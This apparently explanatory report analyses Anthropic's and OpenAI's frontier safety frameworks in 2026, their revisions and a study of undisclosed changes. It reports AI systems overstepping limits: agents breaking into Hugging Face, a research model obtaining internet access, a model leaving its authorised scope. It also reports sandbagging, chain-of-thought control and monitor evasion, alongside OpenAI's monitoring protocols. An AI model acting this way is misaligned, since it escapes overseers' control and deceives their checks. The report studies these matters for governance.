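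Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its assessment of misaligned models on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The limitations it lists include the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. The report also contains Claude's own review of the assessment.

External review is compulsory only when the report covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold and the public version omits so much that a reader could not judge the conclusions. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They receive a nearly complete text and may publish criticism if they leave out confidential details.

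The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals that Anthropic describes as ambitious but achievable, rather than as "hard commitments". Anthropic promises to try not to weaken a goal merely because it cannot meet it. One goal was to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with the results of bounties run since April. A non-binding goal can evidently produce work on time, but Anthropic both set this goal and judged whether it had been met.

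The CFE states also accepted looser limits in return for information, but they could check that information with their own inspectors. Most of what Anthropic publishes is self-reported.

### The case for dropping the promise

Anthropic's main argument was that the danger from AI depends on what every developer does. If one company paused development to improve its safeguards while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, explained the reasoning in more detail. According to Williams and Freund, he acknowledged that the biggest change was the move away from an implied promise to pause. He also thought that sufficient regulation looked unlikely and that the next RAND level, Security Level 5, was not currently possible.

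The problem is real, but the argument depends on Anthropic being safer than whoever overtook it, which Anthropic has an obvious interest in believing. Every leading developer could make the same argument, and if they all acted on it, none would pause. The old competitor clause also already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards once a rival passed a threshold without them. Anthropic instead rewrote the rule in advance, while conceding that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

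Williams and Freund argue that dropping the promise openly may be more honest than waiting to invoke such a clause, because a company that has to invoke it has an incentive to claim that its marginal risk is small even when it isn't.

Anthropic also argued that costly safeguards and the prospect of a pause discouraged it from declaring a threshold crossed. This fits AI R&D-5 well, because that threshold required security against state-level theft. It fits AI R&D-4 less well, because the ASL-3 security that threshold required was already in place by 2026, and the main remaining requirement was a written case.

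Letting an independent tester decide whether a model has crossed the threshold could also address this incentive, without lightening the consequence. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that the best system would probably have third parties judge developers' safety arguments.

### The case against

Critics objected first that people had relied on the promise. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic gave the impression that its commitment to pause was binding, despite the escape clause, and did not correct that impression. Some readers therefore trust its newer commitments less. This objection has merit even if the new policy is better, because a limit is much less useful to people who plan around it once they expect it to change.

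The other main objection is that disclosure does not stop a release. Under version 3.0, Anthropic could publish a report concluding that risk across the industry was unacceptably high and still release the model. Williams and Freund doubt that such a report would attract as much attention as a pause. They think a pause would have been a credible sign that the company took the danger seriously, and might have pushed governments to act.

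Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, included version 3.0 in a list of reasons to question the company's conduct, alongside $500 billion in computing deals and heavy spending on speeding up AI research. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied by listing decisions that had been costly for the company, including delaying its Mythos model, filtering biological content aggressively and refusing to sell to companies based in China. The reply is good evidence that Anthropic sometimes accepts losses for safety, but it does not give outsiders a rule to hold the company to.

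Williams and Freund at first took a rather negative view of version 3.0 but came to see it more positively. They had never thought a pause likely, and they preferred an open change to a promise the company would not keep. They valued the Risk Reports particularly because these cover models used inside the company, which can be dangerous before release. But they thought Anthropic could have made more unconditional commitments without giving up much, such as minimum staffing for its Roadmap goals or board approval before releasing the most capable models. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the extra reporting. They added that if collective action was the problem, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation.

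### Four more versions by July

Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that the AI research threshold meant doubling the rate of progress in AI, not doubling the productivity of researchers. This is the more demanding test, because doubling productivity does not necessarily double progress, but it was consistent with the old definition of AI R&D-5, which also measured progress.

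Version 3.2, issued later that month, tightened the policy by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers.

In May, version 3.3 changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.0 had covered models that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams make weapons far more destructive than the COVID-19 pandemic. Version 3.3 makes the threshold easier to reach by requiring only that the weapon be comparable to COVID-19, but harder to reach by requiring that the model be able to stand in for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, from the design of the weapon to its use. A model that gives an expert team substantial help without replacing such a specialist no longer meets the threshold, even if the weapon is far more destructive than COVID-19.

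Version 3.4, in July, changed the AI research threshold again. Anthropic would now consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress had at least doubled. The rate must be at least double both what Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the increase. Anthropic added that it would not count a case where AI greatly sped up research but other factors held the overall rate steady, because such a trend need not accelerate. This makes sense for a threshold for runaway progress, but it means that a shortage of computing power, for example, could keep the threshold from being met while AI did most of the research.

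The same version reduced the group entitled to a completely unredacted Risk Report from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. It also required Anthropic to disclose when it had redacted the public report.

### Declaring the threshold met

METR, an independent AI safety research organisation, spent 11 weeks examining how Anthropic used AI in its own research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Employees using the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI. If Anthropic had defined the threshold by productivity, its models would probably have crossed it much sooner.

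METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models it had in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Version 2.2 would have required a developer that shared METR's doubt to act as though the models had crossed it. METR had access to private data, but Anthropic could redact what METR published. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's statement that the redactions covered some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk.

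Anthropic applies the threshold to individual models in its system cards, the reports that accompany their release. According to thezvi, the card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, and one for a Haiku model put it at about 1.7. On 9 November, in the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". In an amended prospectus for its stock market listing, filed the next day, it announced that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and the future models it expected. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

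The announcement gives some support to the argument that lighter consequences make declarations more likely. But Anthropic was also under other pressures. METR had published its findings five days earlier, and a company selling shares has legal reasons to disclose its risks. In an earlier version of the prospectus, Anthropic had admitted that it had not always recognised faster progress immediately and might not recognise it in time in future, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. Anthropic was also considering a policy change that would preserve human control over the development of its most advanced models.

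The old AI R&D-5 threshold, which was defined slightly differently, would have required at least ASL-4 security at this point if it had also been met. Under version 3.4, the main consequences are the security research, logging and testing that Anthropic had already planned, and an external review of any heavily redacted Risk Report on models that cross the threshold. Anthropic has a duty to delay only if one of the two conditions about competitors applies.

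### Pauses without a pledge

Anthropic paused some of its training and evaluations in the summer of 2026, after dropping its promise to pause. Version 3.1 of the policy had already made explicit that the company remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate.

On 30 November Amodei announced a further delay. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reported that the company had postponed pre-training its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to strengthen security and alignment. It moved more than 100 additional employees to this work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, instead described a pause in the general release of new advanced models. These are different restraints, because a company can hold back a finished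 model while it trains the next one.

The delay weakens the claim that a company in a race cannot stop alone. Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. The delay also suggests that Williams and Freund may have been too quick to assume that Anthropic would not pause, although a short delay at a time the company chooses is easier than an open-ended one.

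Under the old promise, in version 2.2, Anthropic could have resumed a paused training run only after meeting a security standard written beforehand. In November 2026 it raised the standard and set the new date itself. In the same essay, Amodei called for laws that would let regulators block a model's training as well as its release when they judged the risk unacceptable.

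## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2023–2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but OpenAI still had a comparable promise in writing. Its Preparedness Framework requires it to halt development of a model with "Critical" capabilities until it has specified good enough safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI found that its Astra model might have reached that level in cybersecurity. It paused some of the work, continued the rest under stricter controls and released Astra less than four weeks later. Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on what "halt" and "specified" mean.

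### Scores with and without safeguards

OpenAI (2023) published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 as a beta. It covered four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, persuasion, and model autonomy, which included a model's ability to copy itself or do AI research without people. OpenAI would rate each risk as low, medium, high or critical, first without safeguards and then with them.

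OpenAI could release a model only if the second rating, which took safeguards into account, was medium or lower for every risk, and could develop it further only if every risk was high or lower. A model was rated high, for example, if it gave someone with introductory biology training real help in making a weapon. OpenAI could not release such a model until safeguards brought the rating down to medium, though limiting access to trusted customers counted as a safeguard.

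If a model was rated critical without safeguards, OpenAI also needed dependable evidence that the model would not start critical-risk tasks unless explicitly told to. The limit on development did not apply to work that made a model safer.

These rules had a technical weakness, because OpenAI planned to run the same capability tests on the model with and without safeguards. A model trained to refuse questions about weapons will do badly on a test of weapons knowledge, even if it has the knowledge and would reveal it to a user who got past the refusals. A medium rating could therefore mean only that the testers had not found a way around them.

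### The 2025 revision

The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), replaced the four levels with two. High capabilities significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and Critical capabilities create new routes to it. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
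|---|---|---|
| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, Critical |
| Capabilities with thresholds | Cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion, model autonomy | Cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, AI self-improvement |
| Release | Every risk medium or lower with safeguards | High models need safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Further development | Every risk high or lower with safeguards | Halt at Critical until OpenAI has specified adequate standards, then apply safeguards during development |
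| Testing | Before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubled | Before release, and during development if forecasts justify it |
| Outside checks | Independent auditors would check the test results | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and it is feasible |

OpenAI now assesses each safeguard separately, because it decided that repeating the capability tests was a "flawed approach". This corrected the weakness but removed the pass mark. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel that OpenAI's leadership appoints, now judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can act without the panel, although the board of directors can reverse the decision. Changes to the framework itself follow the same procedure. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an essay responding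 to the revision, says the new structure is more sensible but criticises OpenAI for not specifying how much assurance it needs from the safeguards, and concludes that the framework therefore "isn't much of a commitment".

OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked capabilities because it did not meet new criteria, including the definition of severe harm. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would manage the risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. The exclusion follows from the criteria, since a model that could swing an election might cause great damage without killing anyone. But OpenAI introduced those criteria in the same revision, and the change removed a limit on release. In May 2026, OpenAI covered "harmful manipulation" in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains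 how its practices align with legal requirements in California and the European Union.

The revision also changed the definitions of the highest level, loosening some and tightening others. In 2023, a model counted as critical in cybersecurity if it could find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects". Since 2025 it has been enough to do so in "many hardened real-world critical systems". This lower threshold made the rule stricter, which later mattered for Astra.

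The 2023 framework rated a model Critical if it enabled anyone, even someone with no training, to create a known biological weapon. The 2025 definition of Critical omits this case, so such a model would be rated only High, and OpenAI could continue to develop it without meeting the standards for Critical models. The 2023 framework also rated a model Critical if it could survive and copy itself in the wild. In 2025 OpenAI moved this ability to a list of research topics, with no duty to halt development.

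OpenAI raised its threshold for AI research in 2025. Under the 2023 version, a model reached the threshold if it could conduct research fully autonomously, for instance by finding and confirming a way to halve the computing power needed for a task. The 2025 version requires either a superhuman research agent or a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's equivalent threshold requires a twofold acceleration, compared with OpenAI's fivefold.

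OpenAI prominently disclosed the removal of persuasion. Its change log, which lists only "key changes", also mentions a lower priority for safety drills, but not the loss of the promised audits or the testing trigger tied to computing power. The Decoder noted that the revision came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. Johannes Heidecke, a senior safety official at the company, said automation had helped it strike "a good balance".

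### The marginal-risk clause

Section 4.3 of the 2025 framework allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if a rival develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It may then adjust its requirements if the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change, and its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's. It must also share information to support that last claim.

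The reasoning is much the same as for Anthropic's competitor clause. But OpenAI could keep its safeguards stronger than a rival's and still increase the overall risk by relaxing them. Suppose an attacker has a 50 percent chance of getting dangerous help from a rival's model and a 10 percent chance of getting it from OpenAI's. If the two chances are independent, the attacker has a 55 percent chance of getting help from at least one model (1 − 0.5 × 0.9). If OpenAI relaxes its safeguards until its own figure is 40 percent, its model is still safer than the rival's, but the attacker's overall chance rises to 70 percent (1 − 0.5 × 0.6).

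The main constraint is therefore the limit on overall risk, and OpenAI decides what counts as a meaningful increase. Several developers could each judge their own contribution to be small, yet together add a lot of risk. The third condition does prevent OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer. Neither Anthropic's clause nor the naval escalator clause of 1936 included such a condition.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when the revision appeared. Section 4.2 contains another provision with weaker conditions. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, the risk that other companies' models already create. This risk can therefore influence an ordinary release decision without a public announcement under section 4.3. OpenAI did not invoke the marginal-risk clause in any of its statements on Astra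 between 7 August and 3 September 2026.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the misalignment safeguards

In December 2025 OpenAI was assuming that new models could reach High, according to *OpenAI*, a brief Bloomberg report (Coulton, 2025). In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had not applied the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required. These protect against a model causing harm on its own initiative rather than at a malicious user's direction. OpenAI disputed the group's reading of the framework's wording.

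The relevant row of the framework's table describes the risk that a model able to bypass OpenAI's controls could undermine the company's other safety work "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. The safeguards column in the same row requires protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" and does not mention autonomy.

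If the phrase in the risk column limits the duty, a High model without long-range autonomy needs no misalignment safeguards. If the phrase only explains why the duty exists, every High cyber model needs them before wide internal use. The 1985 dispute over the ABM Treaty was also about how one passage affected a ban in another.

The broader reading fits the text better. The safeguards column states a condition for each of its deployment rules, such as "for external deployment", so the drafters could have added one about autonomy. An appendix also lists evidence that a model cannot act autonomously as one way to satisfy the misalignment standard, which would be unnecessary if the standard did not apply to such models. The essay on the 2025 revision, which was not written in response to this dispute, had already described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers these safeguards.

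Even so, the release alone was not enough to prove the complaint, because the duty applies to large-scale use inside OpenAI. The company could have breached it before the launch, or released the model without breaching it. Another table lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a potential response for any model that is High or Critical in a tracked category, which suggests that OpenAI owed at least a written assessment. The dispute also raised a legal issue, because California can penalise large developers that don't follow their published frameworks.

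If OpenAI relied on the narrower reading, it loosened the rule by reinterpreting it. Under that reading, the rule applies only after a model has shown some autonomy, whereas the broader reading requires OpenAI to show that the model is safe. Because OpenAI had only "treated" the disputed launch as High, it could also present its safeguards as voluntary precautions.

### Hugging Face and the first pauses

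In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Astra was not involved. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model responsible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do.

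OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models that could execute code or use tools with internet access in its research clusters. It then allowed tasks to resume one by one under tighter controls. For two weeks, it also paused some reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks. The paused training was for its latest models intended for release and included some training for Astra.

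Fortune (2026) described this pause as the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of AI development over safety. OpenAI had already suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks, after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed, according to the company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). That suspension restricted the use of a model, while the later pause also stopped some training. Neither began because OpenAI had found a model at the Critical level.

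### Astra from 7 August to 3 September

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests and expert assessments. It began adding stricter security controls and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them. Work that met them could continue, with monitoring of every application in which Astra acted as an agent.

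On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a broader slowdown. The company had put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and was keeping a "significant number" of Astra workloads paused until it had moved them to more secure systems. Other Astra training and evaluation continued, and so did smaller experiments to test the safeguards before the large run.

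| Date | OpenAI's view of Astra | Paused | Continued or resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Cannot rule out Critical | Astra work below the new security requirements | Astra work that met them |
| 18 August | May be Critical | The largest planned run and many Astra workloads | Some Astra training and smaller runs |
| 28 August | No new rating | Some smaller experimental runs | The largest run |
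| 1 September | Critical | Some smaller experimental runs | Preparations for release |
| 3 September | Critical | Nothing further announced | Release, with limits on advanced cyber work |

The new monitoring was expensive. Classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they are expected to stop the activity. OpenAI required this monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, used tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. From 7 August, the requirement covered all use of Astra with tools.

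OpenAI estimated that monitoring would add roughly 20 percent to the inference compute it covered, which is the computing power used to run a model and generate its output. Constantin calls this "a fifth of the machine", which overstates it because the 20 percent applies only to monitored inference. If a training run used 60 units of computing power for monitored inference and 40 for everything else, monitoring would add 12 units, or 12 percent of the run. OpenAI said it would not pass the cost directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

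On 28 August, OpenAI restarted the large run for future versions of Astra, with new safety and security requirements in place. Four days later, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had met the Critical threshold. In expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that gave it control of commands on the host computer. It had also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

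The 2025 definition made this finding easier to reach. The first part of the 2023 definition required that a model be able to attack all software, and breaking into a browser and an operating system would hardly have shown that Astra could do so. The second part, about devising and carrying out new kinds of attack, had not changed, so Astra might still have qualified under the 2023 definition.

### Strict and lenient readings of "halt"

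If a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate standards for safeguards and security. In section 4.4, OpenAI says it expects to update the framework before any model reaches that level. The table sets no deadline, does not define "development" and does not require OpenAI to publish the standards.

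On a strict reading of the framework, all training that made Astra more capable should have stopped on 7 August. Section 4.4 calls for extra safeguards even on models that OpenAI only forecasts will become Critical, so uncertainty about Astra's rating did not justify waiting. The framework lists security practices for High models, and a Critical standard would naturally appear beside them, but OpenAI published none there before it restarted the large run or released Astra. Some Astra training continued throughout, so on this reading OpenAI did not comply.

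On a lenient reading, the duty began only when OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical. By then it had defined stricter controls, stopped the work that fell short of them and judged the remaining safeguards sufficient. "Specified" could mean that staff had written the requirements down internally. The promised update was expected but was not a condition. On this reading, OpenAI complied, and its earlier pauses were precautions that the text did not require.

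The large run fits the text best, since OpenAI held it back, set requirements and then resumed. The lenient reading leaves little of the duty to halt, because a company that can write its own standard in private could discover a Critical model, specify the safeguards the same day and never stop training. The company would still have to apply the safeguards, but that is already a separate duty in the framework.

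Press accounts differed too. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said the framework required slower development, while Fortune described a commitment to pause development at Critical. None of OpenAI's four statements quotes the instruction to halt or explains how the company had met it. The strict reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of the words, and OpenAI did not follow it. But the company did impose real restraints before settling the rating, although it could have waited until it was certain.

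### Releasing a Critical model

OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of disallowed cyber requests that used jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate classifiers and account monitoring were meant to catch many of the requests Astra did not refuse. The framework sets no minimum refusal rate, so outsiders cannot tell how close Astra came to failing.

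The evidence on misalignment was encouraging in one respect. OpenAI built a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. In tests without the usual cyber safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack 56 percent of the time and Astra never did.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release on 3 September, reported that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that the monitors read, and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers told Astra to evade detection, it could underperform on tests unnoticed and sometimes get past the internal monitors during sabotage tasks. One of the main safeguards had therefore become less reliable in the first model that needed it at this level. OpenAI answered that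 Astra was also less likely to break restrictions. The framework permits this argument because it lets good alignment make up for weaker oversight.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI first gave advanced cyber access to a small group of testers, including the US government. An OpenAI spokesperson said the pauses after Hugging Face and the extra safety work had delayed the release by "a certain number of weeks". The company had evidently accepted a commercial cost but did not quantify it.

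By November OpenAI had released another model rated Critical, GPT-6 Cyber, which was built to find and exploit security flaws, to selected customers. It had helped to develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The framework allows such releases with adequate safeguards. In practice, though, Critical had become a level at which OpenAI restricted access, with little public explanation of the halt that was supposed to come first.

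### The promised rewrite

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described the work as already under way. There was no sign of a new version by the start of December 2026, three months after Astra's release, and the April 2025 text appears to have remained in force.

The company changed its practice through separate announcements instead. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be "safety cases", evidence-based arguments about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration and was still working on a framework to codify it.

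The need for better control over training had become obvious eight days earlier. A research model in training had exploited a fault in the network's settings and obtained limited internet access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reported that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI has since built a system that can stop further output from research workloads within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, described a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before outside release. It also argued that frontier training should have no live internet access.

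These measures are stricter than the 2025 text in several respects, and they apply to training that the old framework covered in little detail. But OpenAI can change a practice described in a blog post more easily than a numbered section of a framework with a change log. Until it publishes the rewritten framework, readers must piece the rules together from several documents and guess which parts of the 2025 text still apply.

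It is also unclear who inside OpenAI carries out the assessments. The 2023 framework gave much of this work to a dedicated Preparedness team. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July, which OpenAI denied (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). In November OpenAI agreed to give four outside organisations access to its internal models and systems. One of them, METR, will examine alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). The outside assessors will publish reports, but under the 2025 framework OpenAI's leadership still decides whether to proceed.

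### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI later cited the model as an example of one it had held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

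The decision is good evidence that safety tests could stop a product. A month earlier, OpenAI had cited the first Astra's tendency to stay within its authorised scope as a reason to release it. When the successor did worse in this respect, OpenAI applied the same reasoning against its own commercial interest, though no published pass mark required it to.

Other motives are plausible. The news came eight days after the training incident, when the company was under intense scrutiny. A model that exceeds its instructions is also a poor product as well as a dangerous one, because customers would hesitate to give it access to their files. The case therefore shows that OpenAI will make some sacrifices for safety, but it is weaker evidence of whether the company would keep a written threshold that blocked a model customers wanted.

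OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, said in a proposal that the company's unilateral training pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage (InfoCom, *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*, 1 December 2026). They called for industry-wide capability limits, and each developer would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate before its models passed the next limit. The limits could move as confidence in safety techniques grew, and the proposal left open who would enforce them.

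They suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Perplexity would provide a number where the Preparedness Framework relies on judgement. But Pachocki acknowledged that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published scores, because they are based on its internal code.

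## How visibly twelve AI companies revise their frameworks, and what the law requires

OpenAI's change log for its 2025 framework left out several commitments that the company had dropped. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, found in a September 2026 study that companies' own accounts of their revisions failed to identify 64 percent of material changes. He also found that three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened or removed them. California and the European Union now require companies to explain revisions, but companies can comply without listing every change, and they can still loosen their frameworks.

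### Tracing 710 commitments

Zhu collected 43 files containing the public versions of twelve companies' frameworks. Only seven had issued more than one labelled version: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the South Korean company Naver. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and Nvidia had one each, so the results on revision do not cover them.

He then compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions. For each commitment in the earlier version, he recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated it in the later one. He also recorded commitments that appeared only in the later version, which brought the total to 710 entries. For each material change, he checked whether the company had disclosed it in its own account of the revision, such as a change log or an announcement.

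The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account does not identify. If a revision contains *M* material changes, of which *S* are silent and *P* only partially announced, the two versions of the rate are:

- strict rate = (*S* + *P*) / *M*
- lenient rate = *S* / *M*

Microsoft's February 2026 revision contained 21 material changes. Microsoft announced 3 of them in its change log, partially announced 5 and omitted 13. The strict rate, which counts partial announcements as omissions, is 86 percent (18 of 21), and the lenient rate is 62 percent (13 of 21). One of the partial announcements concerned how often Microsoft would discuss improving the framework. Microsoft extended the interval from six months to as long as twelve, but wrote only that it was "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", so readers could tell that the interval had changed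 but not that it could now be twice as long.

### What the accounts leave out

Companies published an account for eight of the twelve revisions, which together contained 392 material changes. On the strict standard, which counts a change as silent if the company mentioned it only in general terms, 252 were silent (64 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 59 to 69). The lenient standard excludes the 134 changes mentioned only in general terms, which leaves 118 silent changes (30 percent, interval 26 to 35).

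| Revision | Material changes | Share of changes to existing commitments that weakened them | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 82% | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 93% | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 94% | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 74% | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 38% | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 46% | 67% | 42% |
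| Microsoft, 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 69% | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 73% | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | 34 | 63% | No account | No account |
| xAI, August to December 2025 | 9 | 25% | No account | No account |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 44 | 71% | No account | No account |

The twelfth pair, two xAI drafts from February 2025, contained one material change. The overall rates exclude xAI's 88 changes because the company published no account of any of its revisions. Counting them as silent would raise the strict rate to about 71 percent and the lenient rate to about 43 percent. The overall rates also exclude five Anthropic revisions for which the company published a redline, a copy of the text with every edit marked. Zhu assigns these revisions a rate of zero because readers can see every change.

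Longer accounts were not much more complete. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 was more than 14,000 words long but did not identify 58 of the 86 material changes under the strict standard. The share of changes left unidentified tended to be lower when a company published more separate items, but eight revisions are too few to establish a relationship.

Zhu counted 306 changes to existing commitments. Companies weakened, removed or relocated the commitment in 230 of these changes, or 75 percent. Companies also added 173 new commitments, and including them lowers the share to about 48 percent. Neither percentage measures whether a framework became safer overall, because the count gives a new reporting duty the same weight as the loss of a promise to pause.

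Weakenings were also less visible on the strict standard, by which 70 percent were silent, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. On the lenient standard, the figures were 33 and 30 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Companies mentioned the general subject of a change about equally often in both cases, but were more likely to state the direction when they had strengthened a commitment.

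One possible explanation is that organisations prefer to publicise the rules they add rather than the ones they relax. Zhu thinks this fits the pattern better than carelessness, which would leave out both kinds of change equally. But he does not conclude that organisations meant to conceal anything, because the people who write change logs may just be enthusiastic about the new measures.

### How reliable the figures are

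The study's main weakness is that Zhu was the only human coder. Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding under his instructions, and he ruled on disputed cases. Claude models also ran the reliability checks. Anthropic is one of the companies in the study, and nobody has tested whether its models code its own framework differently from its rivals' frameworks.

The lenient rate is especially sensitive to how changes are classified. It fell from 53 to 30 percent when Zhu re-examined 249 disputed entries, mainly because he reclassified many silent changes as partially announced. The strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 percent because it treats both categories alike. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 entries, and their coding closely matched his on which changes were material. On whether a company had announced them, agreement was about 0.6, on a scale where 0 is chance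 and 1 is perfect. Researchers usually require at least 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

The result also depends on whether one counts individual commitments or whole sections. If a company announces one of three changes in a section, two commitments changed silently, but the section as a whole counts as announced if one announcement is enough. Zhu recalculated the rates this way and got 49 percent on the strict standard and 20 percent on the lenient one.

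No comparable figure exists for other industries' rules, so it is unclear whether 64 percent is unusually high. The evidence that weakenings are less visible is less secure than its p-value of 0.022 suggests, because the test treats changes within one revision as independent. The same pattern appeared in seven of the eight revisions, though some contained only two or four strengthenings. The safest finding is that a reader who relies on a company's own account will miss a large share of what changed.

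### How much the texts commit companies to

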